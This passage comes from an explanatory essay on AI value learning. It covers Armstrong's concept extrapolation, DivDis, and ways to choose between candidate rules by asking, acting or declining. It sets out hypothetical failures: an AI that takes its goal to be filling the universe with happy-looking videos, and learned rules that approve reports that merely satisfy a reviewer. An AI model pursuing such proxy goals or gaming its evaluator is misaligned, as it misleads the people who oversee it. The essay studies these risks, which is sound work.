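Armstrong still regards some extensions as better than others. One example in the AXRP interview is the declaration that "all men are created equal". The men who wrote it did not intend to give women the vote, but Armstrong regards votes for women as a successful extension of the principle. He argues that because there is no complete set of values to find, theory doesn't guarantee that an extension will succeed or that it will fail. We need experiments to learn which ways of extending concepts work.

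This leaves open how to judge whether an experiment succeeded. People who believe in equal voting rights today regard that extension as a success, but many people in 1776 would have disagreed. If success means approval by the people who come after the change, the test has some of the same weakness as letting an engineer endorse her own idealization once it is over.

### Training several rules at once

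A developer who can't tell which extension is right can at least avoid training a system on only one. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of a set of pictures in which smiling people have the word "happy" written on them and other people have the word "sad". A system trained on these pictures could classify them by the faces or by the words. If it is later shown a frowning face with the word "happy", it should detect that the two features no longer match and produce both rules as candidates.

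Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn developed a method of this kind, DivDis ("diversify and disambiguate"), in 2022. It trains one neural network with several outputs, each of which has to fit the labelled examples. Training also pushes the outputs to disagree about unlabelled examples from a new setting. A person then labels a few examples, which can be the ones the outputs disagree on most, and the developer keeps the output that best matches those labels.

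If each answer to such a question eliminates half of the remaining candidates, three answers are enough to choose among eight rules, and ten among about a thousand. But the right rule has to be among the candidates. When a picture shows one handwritten zero above another, people see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. As Armstrong points out in the AXRP interview, a computer could also classify the picture by the upper-left curve of either zero, or by hundreds of other details. Which of these it needs to distinguish depends on which ones would lead to different classifications of the unlabelled pictures.

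Harold Benoit and colleagues confirmed in 2024 that methods like DivDis can do much worse when the unlabelled data doesn't suit them, and found that training more candidates doesn't solve the problem. The type of network and its earlier training also made a large difference.

Armstrong reports that a later algorithm, ACE, passed a test based on an old machine learning story. Every picture of a tank in the training data was taken on a cloudy day, so a system could learn to recognise either tanks or darkness. ACE separated the two, but Armstrong adds that an ordinary system could probably pass the same test if it had seen enough pictures of tanks and forests. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a system can handle a situation unlike anything in its training.

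Armstrong hopes these methods can also exclude a more dangerous candidate. An AI that learns from videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to fill the universe with such videos, because that fits its training data perfectly. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong argues that "make actual people happy" should be among the next-best explanations, far ahead of goals involving share prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, a developer who can exclude the video goal would be left with something close to what people want. Armstrong calls this a strong belief but hasn't proved it.

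### What to ask the evaluator

The frowning face is a good subject for a question because people can judge it easily, but the engineer's reports are harder to judge. Suppose a developer trains two rules on the engineer's seven verdicts, and one learns to approve correct reports while the other learns to approve reports that look finished. The rules will disagree about some short reports, and the engineer can eliminate the second rule by checking one of them.

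If the rules are correctness and satisfaction, though, they disagree only about long reports. When the developer asks her about report 10, she approves it, and the developer discards the correctness rule. More careful questioning of the same kind wouldn't help. All extensions of her approval agree on every checkable output by definition, so once only extensions remain, a system that asks for verdicts where its candidates disagree will ask only about outputs that she can't judge reliably.

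The developer can avoid this by making the output checkable, for example by having a debater direct the reviewer to page 2,311. The developer could also ask the reviewer about her standard rather than the report, for example by describing a report that satisfied her until a colleague found the error.

Neither approach works if she can't understand the choice. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer compares this to asking your dog whether you should move to Japan or to Turkey. The dog can tell you whether it wants dinner before a walk, but it has never been abroad, and even after the move it wouldn't understand what the alternative had been. People may be able to learn more about an AI's plans than a dog can learn about Turkey. But if they need the AI to teach them everything relevant, its choice of what to teach may determine their answer.

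### Acting only where the candidates agree

Instead of asking, a system could approve an output only if every remaining rule approves it. How useful this is depends on how many rules the developer has already excluded. If the engineer has three long reports on her desk, her verdicts allow eight extensions. For each report, four extensions approve it and four reject it. The split is even however many uncheckable outputs there are, because every extension that approves a given output has a counterpart that rejects it and is otherwise identical. A system that required all extensions to agree would therefore approve only checkable outputs, so in practice it would follow the short-and-correct rule.

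If the developer keeps only the correctness and satisfaction rules, the system can approve report 8, which is correct and convincing. It won't approve report 10, which is wrong, or report 9, which is correct but too strange for the engineer to accept. This caution could do great harm if report 9's strange conclusion is that the dam will fail next spring.

The candidate rules might also agree and all be wrong. Suppose the developer has several rules meant to track correctness, but each tests only the calculations and not the ground under the dam. A report with sound calculations will pass them all even if it overlooks a geological fault. A system that searches millions of possible reports for one that satisfies every rule is especially likely to find one with an error that all the rules miss. The developer can reduce this risk by adding more varied rules, but each new rule can also cause the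 system to reject good reports.

### Ask, go ahead or decline?

Suppose two rules remain for the valley, one that allows plans to flood up to 10 fields per life saved and one that allows up to 20. Both approve a plan that floods eight fields to save a life and reject one that floods 25, but they disagree about a plan that floods 15. If the correct limit is 20, rejecting this plan loses the equivalent of five fields, because saving a life is worth 20 fields and the plan floods only 15. If the correct limit is 10, carrying out the plan loses the same amount.

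Suppose each rate is equally likely to be correct, and the delay from asking someone costs the equivalent of one field.

| Response | Expected loss, in fields |
|---|---|
| Go ahead | ½ × 5 = 2.5 |
| Decline | ½ × 5 = 2.5 |
| Ask someone who is wrong 10% of the time | 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5 |
| Ask someone who is wrong 40% of the time | 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 |

Asking can be the best response or the worst, depending on how reliable the answer is and how much is at stake. If a mistake meant losing the equivalent of 500 fields, even the person who is wrong 40% of the time would be worth asking, because the expected loss would be 201 fields instead of 250.

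This calculation makes sense only if one of the rates is correct. If nothing makes either of them correct, an answer can't be right 90% of the time, and asking lets somebody choose a rate rather than providing evidence about the true one. Asking is still worthwhile, but the developer should ask someone entitled to decide rather than the person most likely to know. A system that asks thousands of individual questions could collect inconsistent decisions, when the valley needed one public decision about the rate.

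A system also has to recognise when it should ask. Armstrong divides the extension of values into three tasks: noticing that a situation is new in a way that matters to people's values, finding the relevant features, and reaching a good decision, which may include getting outside feedback. The system should keep working if someone paints the dam a new colour, but it should stop before it counts floating farms as ordinary fields. Even the first task therefore requires some understanding of what people care about. Armstrong warns that research on these abilities would probably also make AI systems more capable in general, and favours doing it early, while the systems are weaker and easier to control.

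Declining is safest when someone else can take over or when waiting does little harm. A system can also do more than answer "reject". It could tell the engineer that report 9 is correct if its account of the ground is right, and say which measurement would test that account. For the valley, it could look for a plan that is acceptable at either rate, such as lowering the reservoir for a month while people discuss the farms. That would waste some water but keep both options open. If there is no such plan and a storm is due tonight, people in the valley need to have agreed beforehand what the system should do when nobody has time to answer.
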